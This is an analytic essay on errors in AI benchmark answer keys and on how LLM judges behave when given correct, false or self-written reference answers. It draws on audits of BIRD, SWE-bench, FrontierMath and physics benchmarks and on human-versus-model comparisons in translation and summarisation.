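Zhou, Colaco and colleagues (2026), in *SALUS*, estimated how much of BIRD's full development set is wrong. They had two PhD students label a random sample of 200 items, with two professors settling disagreements, and found that 68 items (34%) had errors. BIRD's maintainers had done their own clean-up in November 2025, but 47 of the 68 errors remained in the updated release.

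The team then used software to check all 1,534 items. Four language models each wrote their own query for every question, and the software, called SALUS, combined comparisons between these queries and the reference into a verdict. It flagged 37.2% of the items in the November release. On the hand-labelled sample, it caught 86% of the faulty items and wrongly flagged 9% of the sound ones. If e is the true share of faulty items, the flagged share should be 0.86e + 0.09(1 − e). Setting this equal to 0.372 gives

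e = (0.372 − 0.09)/(0.86 − 0.09) ≈ 0.37

with a 95% confidence interval of 30% to 43%. The same method gives about 27% for the development set of Spider, an older benchmark.

Zhou and colleagues classify 134 (81%) of a larger set of 166 confirmed BIRD errors as wrong SQL. This overstates the usual share, because 109 of the 166 came from a search for items where the maintainers had changed the reference query but not the question. Still, both text-to-SQL audits found that the human reference was often wrong.

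The error rate an audit finds depends on the auditor's standards. Published estimates for all or part of BIRD's development set range from 7% to over 50%. On BIRD Mini-Dev, Jin and Zhu found errors in 52.8% of items, while an earlier expert audit found them in 32%. Zhou and colleagues count one item as faulty that asks for the hair colour of "the human superhero who is 185 cm tall". Several superheroes fit, and the reference query returns more than one result. A strict auditor would call this an error because the question implies a single answer, but a lenient one might accept the list.

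Zhou and colleagues also calculate that a gap of less than 5.1 percentage points between two systems is unreliable if 37% of the key is wrong, so the top system on BIRD's development set cannot be reliably distinguished from the next 20. The calculation assumes that each correction shifts the gap by the largest possible amount, in a random direction independent of the other corrections. It therefore accounts for noise, but not for a key that consistently favours one system because that system makes the same mistakes as the key.

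### Code and mathematics

SWE-bench Verified had already been through one expert review in 2024, when three software engineers independently checked each of 1,699 candidate tasks and 500 were chosen for the benchmark. For an audit published in February 2026, OpenAI selected 138 of the 500 tasks, all of which its model o3 had failed to solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). In 35.5% of the 138 tasks, the tests required implementation details that the task did not specify. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the task did not mention, and 5.1% had other problems. The 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark because the sample contained only tasks that o3 struggled with, but the 82 faulty tasks mean that at least 16% of the full set is faulty.

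OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, then audited it too and withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of 731 tasks. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of these broken (27.4% of the benchmark), and a separate review with five engineers per task put the number at 249 (34.1%). The reviewers looked for overly strict tests, incomplete or misleading instructions, and tests that let incomplete solutions pass. The engineers chose the last of these as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the agents did so in 4.1%.

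The best published score on SWE-bench Pro was 80.3%. If 34.1% of the tasks are broken, a model that solved every sound task and no broken one would score 65.9%, so the leading model must have passed at least 42% of the broken tasks. Weak tests can explain some of these passes, but not all, even if the model passed all of the 9.4% of tasks that have them. To pass the others, it must have met requirements that the engineers considered unstated or unreasonable, by guessing luckily, inferring them from the surrounding code or recalling them from memory. Using the agents' lower count of broken tasks, the model must still have passed at least 28% of them.

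Neither OpenAI audit includes a fault category for wrong human solutions. The developers' fixes may well be good, and the faults come from using tests written for one fix to judge all others. The audits therefore show that models receive too little credit, and sometimes too much, but not that models write better code than the developers did.

In mathematics, the largest published correction is to FrontierMath, a set of very difficult problems that mathematicians wrote for the research organisation Epoch AI. Other mathematicians checked each problem, and when Epoch AI arranged second reviews of a random subsample, the reviewers found errors in about 1 problem in 20. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) describes the corrected version, which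 appeared in June and addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338, according to the changelog in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026).

The early reviews used a random subsample, so a biased choice of problems is unlikely to explain the jump from 5% to 42%. The reviewers probably missed many errors, which is easy to do when a problem can take a specialist several days to solve. Even the first public FrontierMath example contained a meaningless formula, and the problem's author confirmed the mistake. According to the online post *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, apparently nobody had told the authors about it until the post's writer did.

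Epoch's totals do not separate wrong answers from badly stated problems. *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a post on Digital Applied's company blog, reports that the corrections raised scores across the board but left the rankings largely unchanged. In the BIRD sample, by contrast, corrections changed the rankings substantially.

### The bias of re-checking only failures

For four of the six benchmarks, the physics auditors reviewed only questions on which the original grader had rejected every attempt by GPT-5.6-Sol. The model had one attempt per question on UGPhysics and PRISM-Physics, and up to five on the other two. The auditors did not check the 252 questions it had passed, so they could find only marks that the model had unfairly lost.

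In discrepant analysis, medical researchers retest only the patients on whom a new test and the reference disagree. If both make the same mistake on a patient, the researchers don't retest that patient, and the mistake still counts as a correct result for both.

Suppose a benchmark has 100 questions and 20 of its reference answers are wrong. The table shows a model's marks under the original key, after auditors correct the key only on questions the model failed, and after they correct the whole key.

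| | Questions | Original key | Failures re-checked | Everything re-checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key right, model right | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Key right, model wrong | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Key wrong, model right | 8 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Key wrong, model gives the same wrong answer | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Key wrong, model gives a different wrong answer | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Score** | **100** | **70** | **78** | **68** |

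The model's true score is 68, so the original 70 was slightly too high. Re-checking the 30 failures raises the score to 78, which is even further from the truth. The auditors also find only 10 of the 20 wrong references. Dropping those 10 questions instead of correcting them gives a score of 70/90, or 78%, but the model's accuracy on the 80 questions with a correct key is 75%.

Dropping questions has a large effect on the headline figures in the physics audit, which cut HLE-Physics from 202 questions to 116. GPT-5.6-Sol originally scored 47.3%, or about 95.5 questions' worth of marks. If it had earned all of those marks on the remaining 116 questions, it would have scored 82% on them with the same answers. Its actual score was lower, at 78.7%, so the removals alone could account for the whole rise.

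If the auditors were right about the 86 questions, removing them was still justified, because GPT-5.6-Sol could not fairly have earned marks on them. But the remaining 116 may include other flawed questions that it passed. The selection also favours GPT-5.6-Sol over other models. If it repeated a wrong reference answer and another model answered correctly, the question stayed in the test and counted against the other model.

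The specialists reviewed every question in CMT-Benchmark, and their results suggest that a model can pass many flawed questions. Only 20 of the 50 questions were sound, so a model could earn at most 40% from those. GPT-5.6-Sol originally scored 61%, so it must have earned at least 35% of the available marks on the 30 flawed questions. It probably deserved some of that credit, since a question can omit an assumption and still have the intended answer in its key. Even so, the 252 passed questions in the other four benchmarks probably include some with flaws.

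The size of the bias depends on how easily a model can match a wrong key. A model is unlikely to arrive at −√2 in the star problem by chance, but it could easily pick the keyed option in the multiple-choice electron question. Shared misconceptions and memorised answers make such a match more likely in both formats.

The BIRD experiment avoids the problem because Jin and Zhu's team chose its 100 questions at random and corrected them regardless of how the systems had answered. On average, 16.4 of a system's answers went from wrong to right and 8.0 went from right to wrong, a net gain of 8.4 points. An audit of failures alone would have missed the 8.0 and shown a gain of 16.4 points, almost twice the real improvement.

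The difference was larger when Guo rescored part of ImageNet-Hard, a benchmark of difficult images. Like re-checking failures, adding correct answers to the key can only raise a score. It raised the best classifier's score by 8.0 points, compared with 1.0 point when strict scoring also removed undeserved credit. The benchmark's creators had removed 2,280 images with debatable labels and estimated that 14.7% of the remaining labels were wrong. Guo found that 32% of the images taken from ImageNet had no correct label among the accepted answers.

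Audits can also miss errors when AI systems choose which items people review, as in Jin and Zhu's audit and the SWE-bench Pro audit. Jin and Zhu's agent missed about 14% of the BIRD errors that earlier experts had reported, though the team added those to its count. In the SWE-bench Pro audit, engineers reviewed only the 286 flagged tasks, so the total excludes any faults in the other 445. Guo tested two AI judges on a sample from ImageNet-A, another collection of difficult images. A human annotator who had not seen the judges' verdicts found 14 wrong labels in the sample. The judges agreed on only one of the 14, although they had caught 47% of the wrong labels in a random sample of ImageNet images.

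## What happens when a grader is shown the reference

A rule that compares final answers repeats every mistake in the answer key. An LLM judge also receives the question, so it might detect that a reference is wrong or that an answer improves on it. This would be useful because even expert reviewers miss many faulty references. In experiments, good references make LLM judges more accurate, especially weaker ones. But when the reference is wrong, even strong judges often reject a correct answer because it disagrees with the reference.

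### How a judge uses a reference

*References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a judging prompt called RefEval. It contains an instruction, two candidate answers, a reference answer and a list of criteria, and it describes the reference as "effective and factually correct". The judge has to check each candidate's facts against the reference, work out how the reference fulfils the instruction, and compare how closely each candidate matches it. It then replies with only the label of the better candidate. A second prompt, RefMatch, asks which candidate is more similar to the "ground-truth" reference, given what the instruction requires.

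Shi and colleagues measured each judge's accuracy on 1,385 pairs of answers for which people had already chosen the better one. Accuracy is the share of pairs on which the judge makes the same choice as the people. Because LLM judges can favour an answer for its position in the prompt, each judge saw every pair in both orders, and the reported accuracy is the average of the two passes.

The human choices are also gold labels, and they come mostly from pairs on which people agree. In the largest dataset, which covers summaries, Shi and colleagues kept only the 411 pairs on which the annotators were unanimous. Judges may be less accurate on pairs people disagree on, where it is also less clear what accuracy means.

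### The case for references

Shi and colleagues tested 11 open-weight judges with references written by GPT-4o, a stronger model than any of them. Average accuracy was 79.1% with RefEval and 73.7% with a similar prompt that had no reference. Accuracy rose on all five datasets:

| Dataset | Pairs | Without reference | With reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar-Natural | 100 | 83.4% | 86.8% |
| LLMBar-Adversarial | 319 | 67.8% | 74.9% |
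| MT-Bench | 200 | 70.9% | 76.7% |
| InstruSum | 411 | 71.0% | 74.5% |
| HREF | 355 | 75.4% | 82.7% |

The exact size of the gain is uncertain. The paper's results for individual judges average 75.8% without references and 80.0% with them, a gain of 4.2 points instead of 5.4. Much of the MT-Bench gain also comes from a weak baseline, since an older prompt without a reference reached 76.5% there. But references also helped when judges rated one answer at a time on a scale from 1 to 5, raising the 11 judges' accuracy from 67.8% to 73.6%.

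A judge's prompt needs to explain how to use a reference. When Shi and colleagues added the same GPT-4o references to two older prompts that give little guidance on using them, accuracy rose by only 1.7 and 2.3 points.

Weak judges gained the most. Mistral-7B's accuracy rose from 61.2% to 69.6%, while Llama-3.1-70B's barely changed, from 85.6% to 85.9%, and Qwen-2.5-14B's fell slightly. This would be expected if the reference mainly supplies knowledge the judge lacks. Better references also helped more. With Llama-3.1-70B as the judge on four of the datasets, accuracy was 83.2% without references, 83.4% with references from the small model Tulu-2-7B, and 85.6% with references from GPT-4o.

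There is much less evidence on human references. Shi and colleagues report that high-quality human references also improve frontier judges, but in their test one author only edited GPT-4o's references for 23 of the 319 LLMBar-Adversarial items. GPT-4o had judged all 23 items wrongly with its original references, and the author revised those references without seeing the candidates or the human label. GPT-4o's accuracy on the whole dataset then rose from 86.8% to 88.4%, or about five more items, and three other judges gained 1.8 or 1.9 points. Because the items were chosen from GPT-4o's errors, its accuracy on them had little room to fall, so some of its gain may come from the selection. The test suggests that repairing a poor reference helps a strong judge, but it doesn't show that people write better references from scratch than a strong model does.

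In translation, where professionals usually write the references, the findings paper of the WMT25 evaluation task concludes that references still help. This is compatible with the WMT results in which the human translation no longer ranked first, because a reference can help a grader find mistakes in other translations even if it is not the best translation.

Reference material may not help on tasks where people disagree about quality. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues, 2026) compared the average marks of five LLMs with those of human markers on 55 scripts, each containing five short physics essays. General marking guidance reduced the gap from 13.4 to 12.9 marks out of 100. Adding example scripts with their human marks reduced it to 3.2, less than the 6.8 marks by which two human markers typically differed.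 But with or without this material, the models' ranking of the scripts was essentially unrelated to the human ranking. The examples apparently helped the models match the general level of the human marks, but not identify the better scripts. The human markers hardly agreed on the ranking either, with an average correlation of 0.05 between pairs of markers, so there was little consensus for the models to match.

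### Training with reference-guided judges

Shi and colleagues also used references to train two small models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and a version of Qwen2.5-7B. DeepSeek-V3, a much stronger model, wrote reference answers to 60,000 instructions for about 40 dollars. Each small model first learned to imitate these answers. It then wrote five new answers to each instruction and judged all ten possible pairs itself, with the reference in view. The best and worst of the five became a preference pair for training the model with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no separate reward model.

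These preference pairs contain only the model's own answers, and the judge uses the reference to choose between them. The training therefore assumes that the reference helps the judge rank the answers, but not that it is better than all of them.

The table gives results on two benchmarks, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, in which an LLM judge compares the model's answers with GPT-4's:

| Training | Llama, AlpacaEval | Llama, Arena-Hard | Qwen, AlpacaEval | Qwen, Arena-Hard |
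|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 53.9 | 42.2 | 48.8 | 56.5 |
| Then self-judging without references | 67.5 | 53.8 | 65.1 | 71.8 |
| Then self-judging with references | 73.1 | 58.7 | 70.0 | 74.1 |
| Then judging by ArmoRM, a trained reward model | 73.9 | 58.6 | 66.8 | 72.2 |

Self-judging accounts for most of the improvement over imitation, and references add another 2.3 to 5.6 points. The margins of error overlap on Arena-Hard, so the evidence that references help is stronger on AlpacaEval. Reference-guided self-judging also roughly matched ArmoRM, whose training required preference labels. Rewarding word overlap with the same references, a cruder method, brought Llama to only 56.4 on AlpacaEval.

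Llama also improved when the references came from the weaker GPT-4o-mini, though less on AlpacaEval, where they added 1.8 points to self-judging, compared with 5.6 for DeepSeek-V3's references. On Arena-Hard, GPT-4o-mini's references added 16.6 points.

DeepSeek-V3 scores 84.8 on AlpacaEval and 94.9 on Arena-Hard, so the trained models remained well below the model that generated their references. The experiment therefore shows that references can help a weaker model approach a stronger one, but it didn't test a model that was already better than its references, as may be the case when people wrote them. The final scores also come from LLM judges, so they are only indirect evidence that people would prefer the new answers.

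### When an answer is better than the reference

Both RefEval and RefMatch instruct the judge to discourage "extraneous content" that goes beyond the reference. This rule suits a dataset such as LLMBar-Adversarial, in which the worse answer often has an engaging tone or neat formatting but does not follow the instruction. A judge that penalises additions is less likely to prefer such an answer.

The same rule can count against a better answer. In the bridge closure example, a sensible judge might decide that the exact dates are not extraneous. But the prompt presents the reference as the standard for a successful answer and tells the judge to prefer answers that match it closely. Because the expert left out the dates, the judge has a reason to prefer a vaguer summary.

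Accuracy against human labels would reveal this problem only if the test contained many such cases. The labels in these datasets compare the two candidates with each other, not with the reference, so they do not show how often a candidate was better than the reference or how the judge scored it in those cases. The prompt could instead tell the judge to penalise only additions that are false or irrelevant to the instruction. The judge would then have to assess the additions without help from the reference, and weak judges, which depend on references most, would probably do this worst.

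### Two experiments with false references

Yeadon and colleagues tested the effect of false references on LLM judges, using GPT-3.5's answers to 1,151 physics questions from school exams and textbooks. Three people marked each answer, and the majority mark served as the standard. Five LLM judges then marked the answers without a solution, with the official solution, and with a false one. DeepSeek-V3.2 made the false solutions by altering the official ones, for example by flipping a sign, doubling the main number or changing it by a factor of ten.

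The table shows the average gap between the judge's mark and the human mark, as a percentage of the marks available. The last two columns give the rank correlation with the human marks.

| Judge | Error, no solution | Error, true solution | Error, false solution | Rank correlation, no solution | Rank correlation, false solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 13.1% | 8.3% | 38.1% | 0.80 | 0.64 |
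| Claude Opus 4.5 | 12.0% | 6.5% | 24.9% | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 9.2% | 7.0% | 21.6% | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 18.5% | 11.2% | 36.9% | 0.72 | 0.59 |
| Grok 4.1 | 11.2% | 10.1% | 38.4% | 0.82 | 0.62 |

Every judge did better with a true solution than with none, and much worse with a false one. On the 652 questions where the human grader gave full marks, answers lost between about 29% and 60% of the marks when the judge was given a false solution, depending on the judge. On five questions worth several marks each, all five judges gave zero to a fully correct answer. Using several judges doesn't prevent this, because they are all given the same false solution. Shi and colleagues found that references raised the average agreement between pairs of judges from 76.6% to 81.4%, but a shared reference can also make judges agree on a wrong verdict.

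The rank order stayed largely the same, though the correlations were lower than when the grader saw no solution. One likely reason is that wrong answers seldom match a false solution either, so correct answers still earned more marks on average. However, every solution in this condition was false. In a real answer key where a tenth of the entries are wrong, correct answers to those questions could lose marks while correct answers to the other questions keep theirs.

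Even true solutions caused some mistakes. With them, the number of questions on which all five judges gave full marks to an answer that deserved none fell from 13 to 2, but the number on which all five gave zero to a fully correct answer rose from 9 to 12. Judges tended to reject rounded values, rough estimates and unfamiliar wording, much as rule-based graders reject equivalent expressions. One rejected answer gave the difference between two sports fields as 9.361 yards, where the official solution was 9.4.

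*Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) reports a seemingly opposite result, that judges often ignore a false reference. The study replaced the true references for factual questions from four datasets with false ones. In a plausible swap, GPT-5 supplied a believable wrong answer, such as "glaciers" for "volcanoes" in a question about what Iceland is made of. In a random swap, the new reference was the answer to a different question, and the mismatch was often absurd. For example, one reference named Bing Russell, instead of the tiger Shere Khan, as Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*.

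Thirteen judges then graded two answers to each question, one matching the true reference and one matching the false one. Lee and colleagues count a verdict as correct if it follows the reference the judge was given, so a judge given the false reference scores one point for rejecting the true answer and another for accepting the false one. GPT-4o's accuracy on SciQ, a set of science questions, was at least 97% with the true references, 77.1% with plausible swaps, and 49.8% with random ones.

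### Why the findings appear to conflict

Separating the two kinds of verdict removes much of the apparent conflict. The next table does this for four of the judges on SciQ, where most judges' accuracy fell furthest. All the reference answers in the table are false.

| Judge | True answer rejected, random swap | True answer rejected, plausible swap | Matching false answer accepted, random swap | Matching false answer accepted, plausible swap |
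|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91.8% | 96.4% | 98.8% | 99.8% |
| GPT-4o | 85.5% | 93.7% | 14.0% | 60.5% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 42.1% | 63.5% | 30.3% | 94.1% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 23.1% | 40.8% | 47.1% | 97.3% |

GPT-4o and GPT-5 rejected most true answers, just as the Durham judges often did. GPT-4o's low accuracy comes mainly from the other half of the test, in which it rejected false answers that matched the false reference. Lee and colleagues count these rejections as failures because they study whether judges follow the reference. Someone who wants fair scores would welcome the rejections, but they would not help a correct model, because GPT-4o rejects most true answers as well. The Durham experiment did not test this, because nobody wrote answers to match the false solutions.

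Some of the judges differ from those in Durham. Qwen-2.5-72B accepted 59% of true answers even when shown a plausible false reference, but this was partly because it was lenient. When shown the true reference, it also accepted 31% of the plausible wrong answers. A lenient judge will accept some correct answers that contradict a bad reference, but it will also pass wrong ones when the reference is good.

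A judge's existing beliefs explain much of the variation in Lee and colleagues' results. In one test, they took questions on which a judge's own answer differed from the true reference, and used the judge's answer as the reference instead. The drop in accuracy almost vanished. Judges also followed false references more readily on facts that change quickly, about which they probably have weaker beliefs, than on facts that never change. But GPT-4o's results show that strong beliefs don't always stop a judge from marking a correct answer wrong. The ability to mark well without a solution doesn't always prevent this either. Of the five Durham judges, Grok 4.1 had the second-lowest error without a solution and the highest with a false one.

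Judges were also more willing to follow plausible false references than random ones. The Durham solutions resemble the plausible kind because they keep the form of the official answer and change a number or a sign. Many real key errors, such as a slip in the last line of a calculation, are similar. They also tend to occur on hard questions, where a judge is less likely to know the answer. Judges therefore probably defer most to the kind of mistake that real answer keys contain.

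The prompts explain only part of the result. The Durham judges had to mark by comparing answers with the solution and be strict about awarding credit. Their prompt allowed credit for a different correct method but did not suggest that the solution might be wrong, so a judge that gave zero was arguably following instructions. When Lee and colleagues told GPT-4o to rely solely on the reference, its drop in accuracy on SciQ shrank from 48.7 to 34.1 points with random swaps and from 22.0 to 20.2 with plausible ones. Stricter wording thus makes a judge follow the reference somewhat more closely. Neither study tested telling the judge to solve the problem first and report any reference that seems wrong, which is the instruction that would help a correct model most.

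Letting judges reason before they answer had mixed effects. In the Durham study, telling DeepSeek-V3.2 to think step by step reduced its error with false solutions from 36.9% to 25.3%. DeepSeek's dedicated reasoning model, however, had an error of 39.1%, higher than any judge in the main test. With random swaps on SciQ, step-by-step reasoning increased GPT-4o's drop in accuracy from 48.7 to 66.2 points. Lee and colleagues read 50 cases in which reasoning had led the judge to stop following a randomly swapped reference, and in all of them the judge had overruled the reference based on its own knowledge. With plausible swaps, reasoning made GPT-4o slightly more likely to follow the reference.

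These results mean that an LLM judge may be little better than a rule at scoring a model that is more accurate than its key. On SciQ, with GPT-5 as the judge and plausible false references, a model that always gave the true answer would get credit on only 3.6% of the wrongly keyed questions, while a model that repeated the key's mistakes would get credit on 99.8% of them.

### Judges that write their own reference

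A judge can also use its own answer to the question as the reference. This avoids errors in the official key but introduces the judge's own. Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested this method in *Do Before You Judge*, with 11 judges marking answers from three weaker models. The judge first answers the question. It then receives a second prompt containing its own answer, labelled as a reference, and the other model's answer. It must solve the problem again, compare the results and mark the other model's answer correct or incorrect.

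Without a reference, the judges were too generous. On MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, the share of answers they marked correct was 11 to 22 percentage points higher than the share that was correct. Judges did better on this dataset with self-written references than with ordinary step-by-step judging, but only if they could answer more than about half of the questions themselves. Lin and colleagues expect this threshold to differ between datasets.

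Lin and colleagues also measured the correlation between a judge's ability to answer a question and its ability to mark another model's answer to it. Self-written references raised this correlation by about 0.35 on average, after controlling for whether the other model's answer was correct. They see this as useful because developers can then choose a judge by its scores on ordinary tests. But it means the judge's marking errors are more concentrated on questions it cannot answer. They warn that a judge whose own reference is wrong may penalise a correct answer for not matching it.

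The danger is greatest when the judge is weaker than the model it marks. Suppose a judge answers 60% of questions correctly, a model answers 90% correctly, and the judge accepts only answers that match its own. The judge is wrong on 40% of the questions and the model on only 10%, so the judge must reject correct answers from the model on at least 30% of the questions. The model cannot score above 70%, even if it repeats the judge's mistake on every question it gets wrong.

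In practice, judges don't follow their own answers so rigidly, and Shi and colleagues' results suggest that the average effect is small. With one of the older prompts, self-written references raised the accuracy of the 11 open-weight judges from 72.3% to 73.3%, and GPT-4o's references raised it to 74.0%. When GPT-4o was the judge, using its own references with that prompt lowered its accuracy from 86.9% to 86.3%. With RefEval and the same kind of reference, its accuracy was 87.6%.

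## Open-ended work in which model answers are compared with experts'

In translation, summarisation, medical advice and office work, researchers have compared models' answers with experts' without assuming that the experts' are better. Judges preferred the model's answer in many of these comparisons, though how many depends on who wrote the expert's answer, who the judges were and which qualities counted.

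### Entering the reference as a contestant

Reiter's objection to scoring better-than-human texts by their similarity to human ones has some force even when no model is involved. *References Matter* (2025) took three datasets with several human summaries of each document and scored every summary against the others using ROUGE-L, which measures overlap in wording on a scale from 0 to 100. The averages were only between 25 and 29, even though all of these summaries are themselves references.

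The alternative is to judge the reference blind, alongside the models' answers. The expert and the models do the same task from the same material, and people who know the work well enough to judge it receive all the answers in random order, without names attached.

*Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2024) describes Error Span Annotation (ESA), the protocol that WMT used for most languages. An annotator reads the source and a translation, marks each error as minor or major, and then scores the passage from 0 to 100. The organisers test which differences in score are larger than chance would explain, and group the entries into clusters so that those in different clusters differ reliably, though those in the same cluster may not. A human reference in the top cluster, which WMT calls the winning cluster, is therefore among the best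 entries but need not be first.

These comparisons depend on reliable judges. In 2024, WMT checked its judges by replacing parts of some translations with random text, which produced sentences such as "He postponed the meeting squirrels are never." In the final data, 96% of the damaged passages scored lower than the originals. In a similar check by Kim and colleagues on their own benchmark, native speakers preferred the clean reference to the damaged one in 99.8% of cases. These checks catch careless judges, but the differences between a professional translation and a strong system's output are rarely so obvious. Reiter warns that rating scales work less well on high-quality machine text, especially with crowdworkers, some of whom have a language model do the rating for them. He reports a shift towards asking knowledgeable people to mark specific problems, as WMT does.

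Blinding is also imperfect, because a judge who has read many chatbot replies may recognise one by its style, and organisers cannot remove the style without changing the text.

### Translation

In the WMT24 results tables, human references were in the winning cluster for 8 of 11 language pairs. The exceptions were translations from English into Hindi, Ukrainian and Chinese. The count in the paper's summary is 7.

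Before annotators judged the references, the organisers used GPT-4 to estimate the number of errors in each one. The Russian and Hindi references came out worst. The agency that supplied the Russian translations improved them after seeing the scores, while the Hindi agency replied that its translations were flawless. Annotators later put the Hindi reference in the third cluster, with 88.5 points against 91.3 for the best system, while the Russian one came first. The Ukrainian reference also finished in the third cluster, although the GPT-4 check had found few errors in it.

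No 2024 reference came first in Kim and colleagues' ranks. For two of the three language pairs, this is consistent with the WMT24 clusters, because an entry can be in the winning cluster without ranking first. From English to German, for example, the winning cluster included 13 of the 19 entries, among them both human references. The results do disagree for English–Spanish. ESA annotators put the reference alone in first place, but it came eighth of 15 in the data Kim and colleagues used, which came from annotators who classified errors by type. The best Spanish systems were close to flawless under both protocols, so a few error marks can move an entry several places.

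Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, report a harder test. The organisers selected difficult source texts for several of the domains and had professional agencies translate them. Human references reached the winning cluster for only 6 of the 15 pairs that had one. The table gives the 13 pairs scored with ESA:

| Language pair | Human reference | Best system | Annotators |
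|---|---|---|---|
| English–Icelandic | 87.5 | 77.6 | 5 |
| English–Estonian | 83.1 | 78.8 | 8 |
| English–Japanese | 89.2 | 85.8 | 40 |
| English–Egyptian Arabic | 78.5 | 77.0 | 3 |
| English–Maasai | 9.6 | 9.8 | 4 |
| English–Bhojpuri | 92.6 | 94.9 | 4 |
| Czech–Ukrainian | 90.1 | 92.9 | 7 |
| English–Ukrainian | 87.3 | 90.3 | 2 |
| English–Czech | 84.5 | 88.7 | 1 |
| English–Serbian | 88.7 | 94.2 | 4 |
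| English–Chinese | 82.1 | 88.4 | 39 |
| Czech–German | 82.8 | 90.7 | 1 |
| English–Russian | 70.5 | 83.4 | 6 |

In the other two pairs, Japanese–Chinese and English–Korean, the human reference scored highest, though for English–Korean its lead over two systems was too small to be reliable. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro matched or beat the human reference in 10 of the 15 pairs.

Eight of these pairs were judged in both campaigns. Human references were in the winning cluster for six of the eight in 2024 and three in 2025. The texts and some of the translators and annotators also changed, so better systems probably don't fully explain the drop. For two pairs, the result also depends on a single annotator's opinion.

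The human reference falls outside the winning cluster if at least one of about 18 systems is reliably better, so staying inside is a demanding standard for a single translation. In 13 of the 15 pairs, the reference still outscored more than half of the systems.

A machine translation researcher with experience of human translation re-examined the English–Serbian result. In the official annotations, the researcher found unmarked words that do not exist in Serbian and correct passages marked as errors. The researcher then re-annotated nine translations of 40 documents, also marking unusually idiomatic passages. The human translation did better than in the official results and was about level with GPT-4.1. About 4.2% of the human translation's words were in idiomatic passages, compared with about 3.5% of Gemini's. But Gemini still had clearly fewer errors and a higher overall score. It produced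 7 of the 15 translations in which the researcher found no errors, while the human translators produced 3. This is one person's judgement of a small sample, but it suggests that careless annotation explains some of the human reference's low rank but does not explain Gemini's lead.

WMT (2026) announced that any references in that year's campaign would be machine translations that people had edited or that software had selected and reviewed. *In the Blind* (2026) reports that the human evaluation included one such set, named PseudoRef. The series of comparisons between systems and a translator working from scratch therefore ends with the 2025 results, at least in the reference sets.

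### Summarisation

Two studies of summaries reached opposite conclusions. *References Matter* used GUMSum, a dataset that covers 12 genres and has five human summaries of each document. Three master's students in computational linguistics rated the human summaries of 48 documents alongside those of four language models, without knowing who had written which. They rated each from 1 to 5 for coherence, consistency with the source, fluency and relevance, and chose the best and worst summary of each document. The figures for "humans" are averages per summary over the five writers:

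| Writer | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance | Chosen best | Chosen worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | 4.75 | 4.48 | 4.82 | 4.26 | 17% | 3% |
| GPT-4o | 4.42 | 4.61 | 4.74 | 4.07 | 11% | 12% |
| Qwen 2.5 (7B) | 4.66 | 4.33 | 4.68 | 4.23 | 16% | 12% |
| Llama 3 (3B) | 4.71 | 4.14 | 4.78 | 4.09 | 12% | 20% |
| Humans | 4.54 | 4.48 | 4.70 | 4.22 | 9% | 10% |

The paper concludes that the models' summaries typically scored higher than the human ones, which is a generous reading of the results. Of the 16 model scores, 9 are above the human average, 6 are below it and 1 is equal. Six of those 9 are for coherence and fluency. On consistency, only GPT-4o beat the human average. The votes for best summary favour the models somewhat more clearly. Humans wrote five of the nine summaries of each document (56%) but received about 45% of the votes.

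*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) compared human reference summaries with those of five much newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The five datasets include very long documents, groups of documents, scientific papers rewritten for the public, and legal texts in 24 languages. For each item, three crowdworkers rated the six summaries blind and then ranked them. The human summary ranked above a given model's in 66% to 90% of cases, depending on the model. It scored 0.17 to 0.51 points out of 5 higher than the models' summaries on informativeness and faithfulness, but 0.13 to 0.25 lower than GPT's and Claude's on coherence.

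The results for individual qualities are easier to reconcile than the headlines. In both studies, some models wrote more coherent summaries than people did, and people did comparatively well at staying true to the source. The winner then depends on how much each quality counts. Take the small Llama model in the GUMSum study, which beat the human average by 0.17 on coherence and fell short by 0.34 on consistency. If w is the weight given to consistency and 1 − w the weight given to coherence, Llama's lead is

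0.17(1 − w) − 0.34w = 0.17 − 0.51w

Llama is ahead only if consistency counts for less than a third of the total. We can't tell from the ratings which weight is right. Someone deciding whether to open a document may care mostly about readability, while someone who will act on the summary alone needs it to be accurate.

How a quality is defined can affect the comparison as much as how heavily it is weighted. Suppose a journalist summarising a paper on neutrinos adds that they rarely interact with matter, which the paper doesn't mention. A judge who checks the summary only against the paper will count this as an invention, while one who consults an encyclopaedia will find it true and helpful. Liu and colleagues broke summaries into separate claims and checked them against outside sources with four automated methods. Human summaries scored 0.04 to 0.13 higher than the models' on average. When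 only claims found in the source document were accepted, the human references fell below the models' average on one dataset, which consists of scientific papers rewritten for the public, a task that includes explaining background. Four of the five prompts forbade the models to add outside information, so different instructions may account for some of the human lead on informativeness.

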